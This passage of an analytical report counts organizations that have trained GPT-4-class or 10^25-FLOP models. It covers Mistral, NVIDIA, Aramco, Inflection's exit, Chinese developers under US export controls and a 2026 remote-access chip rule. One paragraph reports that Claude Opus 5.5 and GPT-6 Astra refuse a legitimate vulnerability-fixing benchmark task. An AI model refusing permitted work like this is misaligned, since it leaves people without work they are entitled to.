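On this basis, the run would fall below 10^25 FLOP only if the chips averaged less than about 22% of their top speed. The average could have been that low. By the usual rule, 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would mean about 60 trillion training tokens, four times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Mistral also probably spent part of the two months on reinforcement learning, which tends to use chips less efficiently.

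At September's rental price for a B200, the chip time for the final run would have cost about $37 million, around 1% of the €3 billion that Mistral had raised shortly before. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls that the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Even for a start-up, the final run was a small part of what it needed to keep competing.

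### NVIDIA, Aramco and the Gulf states

NVIDIA sells chips to most of the other developers in the table, but it keeps training its own models. On 1 December 2026, it announced the Nemotron 4 family, whose first model is due in early 2027.

NVIDIA has less need than OpenAI or Anthropic to make money from its models. It gives many of them away, often with training data and recipes. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (2026), Briski presents them as a foundation that organizations can customize and run on their own infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure will presumably contain NVIDIA chips. A forecaster who compared training costs with income from selling access to the model would have had no reason to expect NVIDIA on the list.

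Metabrain, a model from Saudi Arabia's state oil company, Aramco, is one of the borderline cases at the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's list has no newer model from Aramco, so the company may have done one large training run and stopped.

Aramco, an oil company, is consistent with a cost projection because it can afford the expense. It doesn't match BIS's description of the companies above its thresholds as well-resourced technology companies, although BIS was describing only US companies. A forecast that listed the well-known AI companies would also have missed Aramco.

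State-backed efforts elsewhere in the Gulf have not reached 10^25 FLOP, as far as outsiders can tell. The best-known early model, Falcon-180B from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In April 2024, that was the most compute used for any downloadable model in the survey by Rahman and colleagues. But only two of the survey's 81 models came from government institutions, compared with 71 from companies.

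Fortune (2026) lists the UAE, South Korea and Israel among the countries that still want "sovereign AI", meaning systems that don't depend on American or Chinese technology. Some of the government money goes to local companies instead of state laboratories, so a future entrant might be more like Mistral than the Technology Innovation Institute.

### Inflection's exit

Inflection is the only clear case of a developer that passed 10^25 FLOP and then left. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, launched it in 2022. It raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and released a chatbot called Pi, which had millions of weekly users. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Suleyman, along with another Inflection co-founder and most of the staff.

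Inflection could easily have afforded more training runs. It had raised more than $1.5 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024), and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or roughly $20 million at $3 an hour. Fierce Network's *Microsoft forms new AI division led by Inflection, DeepMind cofounder* reported that Inflection had also been planning a cluster of more than 22,000 H100s. At 40% of their top speed, 22,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four and a half months.

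Getting enough users and income seems to have been the bigger problem. Robison (2024) notes in *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection* that Pi's millions of users were apparently not enough in a crowded and expensive market. Inflection continued under a new chief executive but switched to building custom chatbots for businesses. No later Inflection model appears on Epoch AI's list.

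The people who left Inflection kept working on large models. Langford, who helped set up a research group at Microsoft, writes in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that former Inflection leaders now run Microsoft's AI division and that scaling is their core philosophy. Inflection's exit probably helped Microsoft become a developer of large models two years later. A forecast that subtracted one developer in March 2024 would not have reflected this. Neither would a cumulative count, which can never fall and therefore still includes Inflection.

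### Other retreats and mergers

The German start-up Aleph Alpha had also stopped competing to build large language models before Cohere, a Canadian developer, agreed to take it over in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. The table omits Aleph Alpha, Adept and Character.AI because none of them had a model known to have met either standard. Adept and Character.AI, both American start-ups, lost their leaders to Amazon and Google in 2024.

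The 7-out-of-9 survival rate at 10^25 FLOP covers only developers that reached that scale, so it leaves out start-ups such as these, which gave up earlier. The share of 2023's well-funded AI start-ups still training large models in 2026 is probably lower.

AI21 Labs and Reka AI may be retreating more quietly. In December 2025, each had only one model above GPT-4 on Arena, and by a small margin. They may have stopped submitting models, but a company keeping up with the frontier would normally have had several models well above GPT-4 by then.

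New companies are still trying to enter. Reflection AI, which wants to build open models, agreed in June 2026 to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power. IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026) puts the whole deal at $6.3 billion, which would cover three and a half years. Reflection would pay $1.8 billion a year, which may be more than Inflection raised in all its time as a frontier developer.

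### Why organizations with enough money didn't train

The simplest reason not to train a GPT-4-class model is that better ones are free to download. In October 2026, Mistral published the parameters of Large 4, so a company can now use it without paying for its two-month training run. The American start-up Prime Intellect passed GPT-4 on Arena by adapting an open-weight model from China's Zhipu.

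Open releases can also encourage entry. When NVIDIA publishes its data and recipes, it saves newcomers some of the work of learning how to train a model. But this only matters to companies that already have another reason to want their own model.

Companies can also pay for access to another developer's model, and Microsoft relied heavily on this option. It had a $13 billion partnership with OpenAI and built products on OpenAI's models. The two companies changed their terms in April 2026. In Sweezy's account, this freed Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI, and its in-house models followed within weeks. The agreement thus seems to have delayed the entry of one of the richest potential developers, which forecasters could not have predicted from estimates of training costs.

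Companies that depend on access to closed models can lose it. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about this. Closed models also refuse some legitimate work. On one test that requires reproducing and then fixing a real software vulnerability, Mistral reports a score of 82% for Large 4, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse the task. These are good reasons for a company to want a model it can control, but an open-weight model provides most of that control without the company having to train its own.

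People who know how to train large models are scarce. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million after hiring most of its 70 employees (South China Morning Post, *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*). That is more than $9 million for each person who moved. Most of the payment was formally for a software license, but Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's better models, so it probably wanted the people more than the software.

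The shortage was still visible in 2026. xAI spent six to eight months rewriting its software for training and running models, and brought in engineers who had worked on SpaceX's satellites and rockets. Langford knows of at least four attempts within Microsoft to build the software needed to train a model, and describes the effort as substantial. A bank or a carmaker with the same budget would presumably find it much harder than Microsoft does.

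Developers also earn little from a model that only equals an old one. By late 2026, a developer that had just matched GPT-4 would be competing with free models and with cheap, better ones such as GPT-5 nano, and selling access would hardly cover its staff costs.

Owners of chips have an even better reason not to train models, because they can rent the chips to someone who will. SpaceX's deal to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic is worth $15 billion a year, about four times what xAI and X together were earning at the end of 2025. SpaceX can still train models elsewhere, but it can't use the chips it rents to Anthropic for Grok. When leading developers will pay this much, they tend to get the chips, even in data centers that other companies own.

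Wealthy organizations can also buy part of a developer. Samsung led Mistral's €3 billion round, which also included the chip-equipment maker ASML and the government of Luxembourg. Schwarz Group, a German retailer and the main backer of the merger between Cohere and Aleph Alpha, committed €500 million, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). That would pay for about three training runs of 10^26 FLOP at October 2026 prices, but Schwarz Group decided to finance an experienced developer instead of becoming one.

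The forecasts of 2023 and 2024 covered some of these reasons. Pilz and colleagues allowed for both scarce engineers and free models. The Google memo predicted that free models would do more to strengthen outsiders than to make their own training runs unnecessary. Scharre assumed a ban on open releases, which would have removed one of the best reasons not to train a model. Without that ban, his cost curve was likely to overstate the number of entrants.

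Those forecasts were much less useful on partnerships that discourage a company from competing, on chip rental prices high enough to make renting out chips a better use of them than training, or on how many developers would give up. Kumar and Manning's later projection didn't model exits either. In April 2025, 13 months after most of Inflection's staff had left for Microsoft, they cited the company as one of the newcomers that might increase the number of developers at the largest scale.

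## Chinese developers under chip export controls

Scharre's main cost curves assume that a developer can buy the latest chips. Since October 2022, the US has tried to keep those chips from China, where many of the likely entrants were. Chinese developers still reached GPT-4's level. By November 2026, 14 had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP or matched GPT-4, compared with 17 developers in the rest of the world. In 2025 and 2026, most measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Scharre had projected a lag of two to three years for a country without new chips, but he assumed controls with no gaps, and the actual controls had large ones.

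### The controls and Scharre's projection

The US Commerce Department issued the controls on 7 October 2022 and expanded them on 17 October 2023. They cover advanced AI chips, including chips made outside the US, and the machines that make them. The 2022 version stopped sales of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which exchange data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies bought about 100,000 of these, according to Scharre, before the 2023 version banned them too.

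Scharre calculated what would happen to a buyer who never got a better chip than the A100, which came out in 2020. Computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years for everyone else, so the restricted buyer pays more by a factor of:

cost penalty = 2^((year − 2020) / 2.1)

This comes to nearly four in 2024, five in 2025 and ten in 2027. A frontier model that cost other developers $280 million in 2024 would cost the restricted buyer about $1 billion. (The captions of two of Scharre's charts put the cut-off at 2022, but his numbers only work with 2020.)

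Restricted developers would still benefit from better algorithms. Scharre thought these alone would cut the cost of matching GPT-4 from $50 million on current chips to $7 million by 2024. The same proportional cut to the $100 million he gives for a restricted buyer would leave a cost of about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could still afford.

He concluded that these developers could match frontier models after two to three years, and his two doubling times imply a lag of roughly that length. Each year without new chips puts a restricted developer another 1/2.1 of a doubling behind in hardware, and algorithmic efficiency takes 8.4 months to double. The time algorithmic progress needs to make up the difference therefore grows by 8.4/2.1, or four months, every year. With the same budget as the model's original developer, a restricted developer would need 16 months to match a frontier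 model from 2024 and 28 months to match one from 2027.

The projection held only if the controls were "maximally effective" and new training methods stayed widely available. Scharre didn't expect the first condition to hold automatically. He called the cost penalty an upper bound, thought the immediate effect of the controls was probably marginal, and warned that the US would also have to stop large-scale smuggling and the rental of chips in other countries.

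### A forecast of the first large Chinese run

Forecasters on Metaculus predicted, without such conditions, when a Chinese lab would train a model with at least 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of GPT-4's estimated compute. The question, *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model* (2023), opened on 30 May 2023, between the two rounds of controls. The median of 14 forecasters was 3 July 2024, and they put half of the probability between 29 February and 5 November 2024. The question resolved to 28 May 2024, five weeks before the median.

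Later evidence makes the forecast look less accurate. Epoch AI now estimates that Zhipu's GLM-4 (0116) used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the amount in the question. The "0116" in its name suggests a date of 16 January 2024. If that is right, the true answer was at least five and a half months earlier than the median, and the forecasters had underestimated how fast Chinese labs would scale up. Forecasters could update their forecasts as news came in, so the median may not show what they thought in May 2023.

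### The Chinese entrants

The table lists the Chinese developers that passed 10^25 FLOP, or matched GPT-4 on Arena or Epoch AI's index with a model they trained themselves. Some may have qualified earlier than the date given, as with the developers outside China.

| Developer | First known to qualify | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | January 2024 | GLM-4, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| ByteDance | 2024 | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
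| Alibaba | September 2024 | Epoch AI's index |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | Epoch AI's index and Arena |
| Tencent, 01.AI | By the end of 2024 | Arena |
| Huawei | April 2025 | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Moonshot, Baidu, Meituan, MiniMax, Ant Group, StepFun | By December 2025 | Arena |
| Xiaomi | By November 2026 | Arena |

Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei are the only Chinese developers clearly on the compute list, though Alibaba also belongs there if the speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max is right. Huawei designs its own AI chips and presumably trained Pangu Ultra on them. If so, a training run of this size no longer required American chips by early 2025.

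China accounts for most of the recent growth in the number of GPT-4-class developers. Seven of the ten that joined the strict Arena count between the end of 2024 and November 2026 are Chinese. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also described a growing number of Chinese companies at China's frontier. A forecaster who excluded China because of the export controls would have missed nearly half of the developers.

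The controls probably didn't delay the first Chinese GPT-4-class models by much. Alibaba matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index 18 months after GPT-4's release, only two months after Meta and Mistral, whose chip purchases the controls didn't restrict.

### How far behind the frontier

According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 came from the US, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four months to 14. (The maximum is shorter than Alibaba's 18 months, perhaps because Epoch AI measures the gap differently or has revised some scores.)

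In November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the index, the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which were not public, and found that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier and similar to GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, it looked about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible, because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and the model also matches GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index.

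Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came closer to the US frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary score for Epoch AI's index, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. However, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot may have concentrated on them.

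| Date | Model | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | about 7 | Epoch AI's index |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 8 | CAISI's tests |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 2 | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 | Epoch AI's index, preliminary |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 | Artificial Analysis index |

All of these figures measure how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. China can take longer than that to match today's best American model. By scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 in March 2027, a lag of 11 months.

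The lag also varies by subject. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse than the latest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits. None of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks covered cybersecurity.

The overall lag was longest for GPT-4-era models and has since shortened. Scharre's assumptions implied that it would instead grow by four months a year.

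### Where the computing power came from

Chips that Chinese companies bought legally were enough for the first of them to reach GPT-4-class AI. A company with 5,000 H800s, a twentieth of the A800s and H800s sold before the 2023 ban, could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months at 40% of the chips' top speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s with less compute than that. The chips sold before the ban are a much weaker explanation for how Chinese companies could compete at the frontier. Even 100,000 H800s would need almost five months for a run the size of Grok 4's, and the real stock included slower A800s and was spread across many companies.

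It is less clear which chips Chinese developers have used since. *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Moonshot's disclosures point to NVIDIA chips made to comply with the export rules, plus chips from another, unnamed company. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to NVIDIA's GB300s, which the controls cover. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used different chips for different work. Access to GB300s doesn't necessarily mean smuggling, since a company can rent them abroad.

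The evidence that Chinese developers rented computing power for their 2026 models is stronger than the evidence that they used smuggled chips. When Scharre wrote his report, the controls didn't cover cloud services. According to Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (2026), Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and gives priority to overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

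Chinese developers themselves emphasize efficiency. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", as Fortune (2026) reports. In Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company says that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. It uses only 16 of the model's 896 experts, or specialized parts, at a time. Epoch AI's estimates for earlier models show how little compute some Chinese developers needed:

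| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

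Four months after Grok 4, Kimi K2 Thinking scored within about two points of it with less than 1% of its compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has almost the same compute and score as Alibaba's Qwen3, so this kind of efficiency isn't unique to China, and export controls can't be the only reason for developing such methods. Zhipu's GLM-4.6, from September 2025, used little more than a third of the compute of its GLM-4. A lack of chips could have forced that reduction, or Zhipu may have found that it could do better with less.

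Some of the apparent efficiency probably comes from distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. The Decoder suggests that this could explain K3's weak cyber results, if Moonshot collected mostly answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. But a choice not to train for cyber tasks would also explain them. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. This would fit large-scale distillation, but scaling01 considers it weak evidence, and catching up may just be easier than leading.

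Distillation also goes from Chinese models to American ones. According to Fortune, the American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its first model.

The best evidence that distillation matters is that Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation at American companies were part of the reason. This account comes from one anonymous source, and a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters can be late for many reasons. Still, rented chips and distillation probably explain much of how Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier, though legally bought chips seem sufficient to explain how they reached GPT-4's level.

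### Conditions that never held

The controls never cut China off in the way Scharre assumed, so events didn't disprove his projection. Chinese companies could buy chips newer than the A100 until October 2023, and for three more years they could rent chips they weren't allowed to import.

His condition about training methods was only partly met. The leading American companies kept most of their methods secret, which should have made the lag longer than he projected. But detailed publications by DeepSeek and others, together with distillation, seem to have more than offset that secrecy.

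People who quote "two to three years" without the conditions treat it as a forecast about China. That forecast was three to five times the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI has measured. Even a buyer completely cut off would probably have faced a smaller penalty than Scharre projected, because the penalty grows only if computing gets cheaper for everyone else. By October 2026, a fixed amount of compute cost about three times what his curve gives. If older chips had kept their price, the penalty would have been about a third of his figure.

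### The rule on remote access

The US moved closer to meeting Scharre's first condition with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a license for advanced chips used in a data center anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

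BIS's interim final rule gives data centers that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for many chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will end up in China. The law firm calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so it's still disputed whether Chinese companies were breaking the rules.

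"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has about 989 × 16, or 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The limit applies to all of a data center's Chinese customers together, and sites that operate together count as one data center.

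According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Zhipu had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, a gap still within the range Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

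Longer gaps between releases would not alone produce the lag Scharre projected. If Moonshot releases a model every 12 months instead of every six, the average age of its newest model will rise from three months to six. That adds three months to the average lag, provided each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. A chip shortage would probably also make the models weaker, which could lengthen the lag further.

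The rule will affect the number of Chinese developers at the frontier much more than the number that can match GPT-4. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to complete one of 10^26. But they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months and complete a run the size of gpt-oss-20b's in 12 days.
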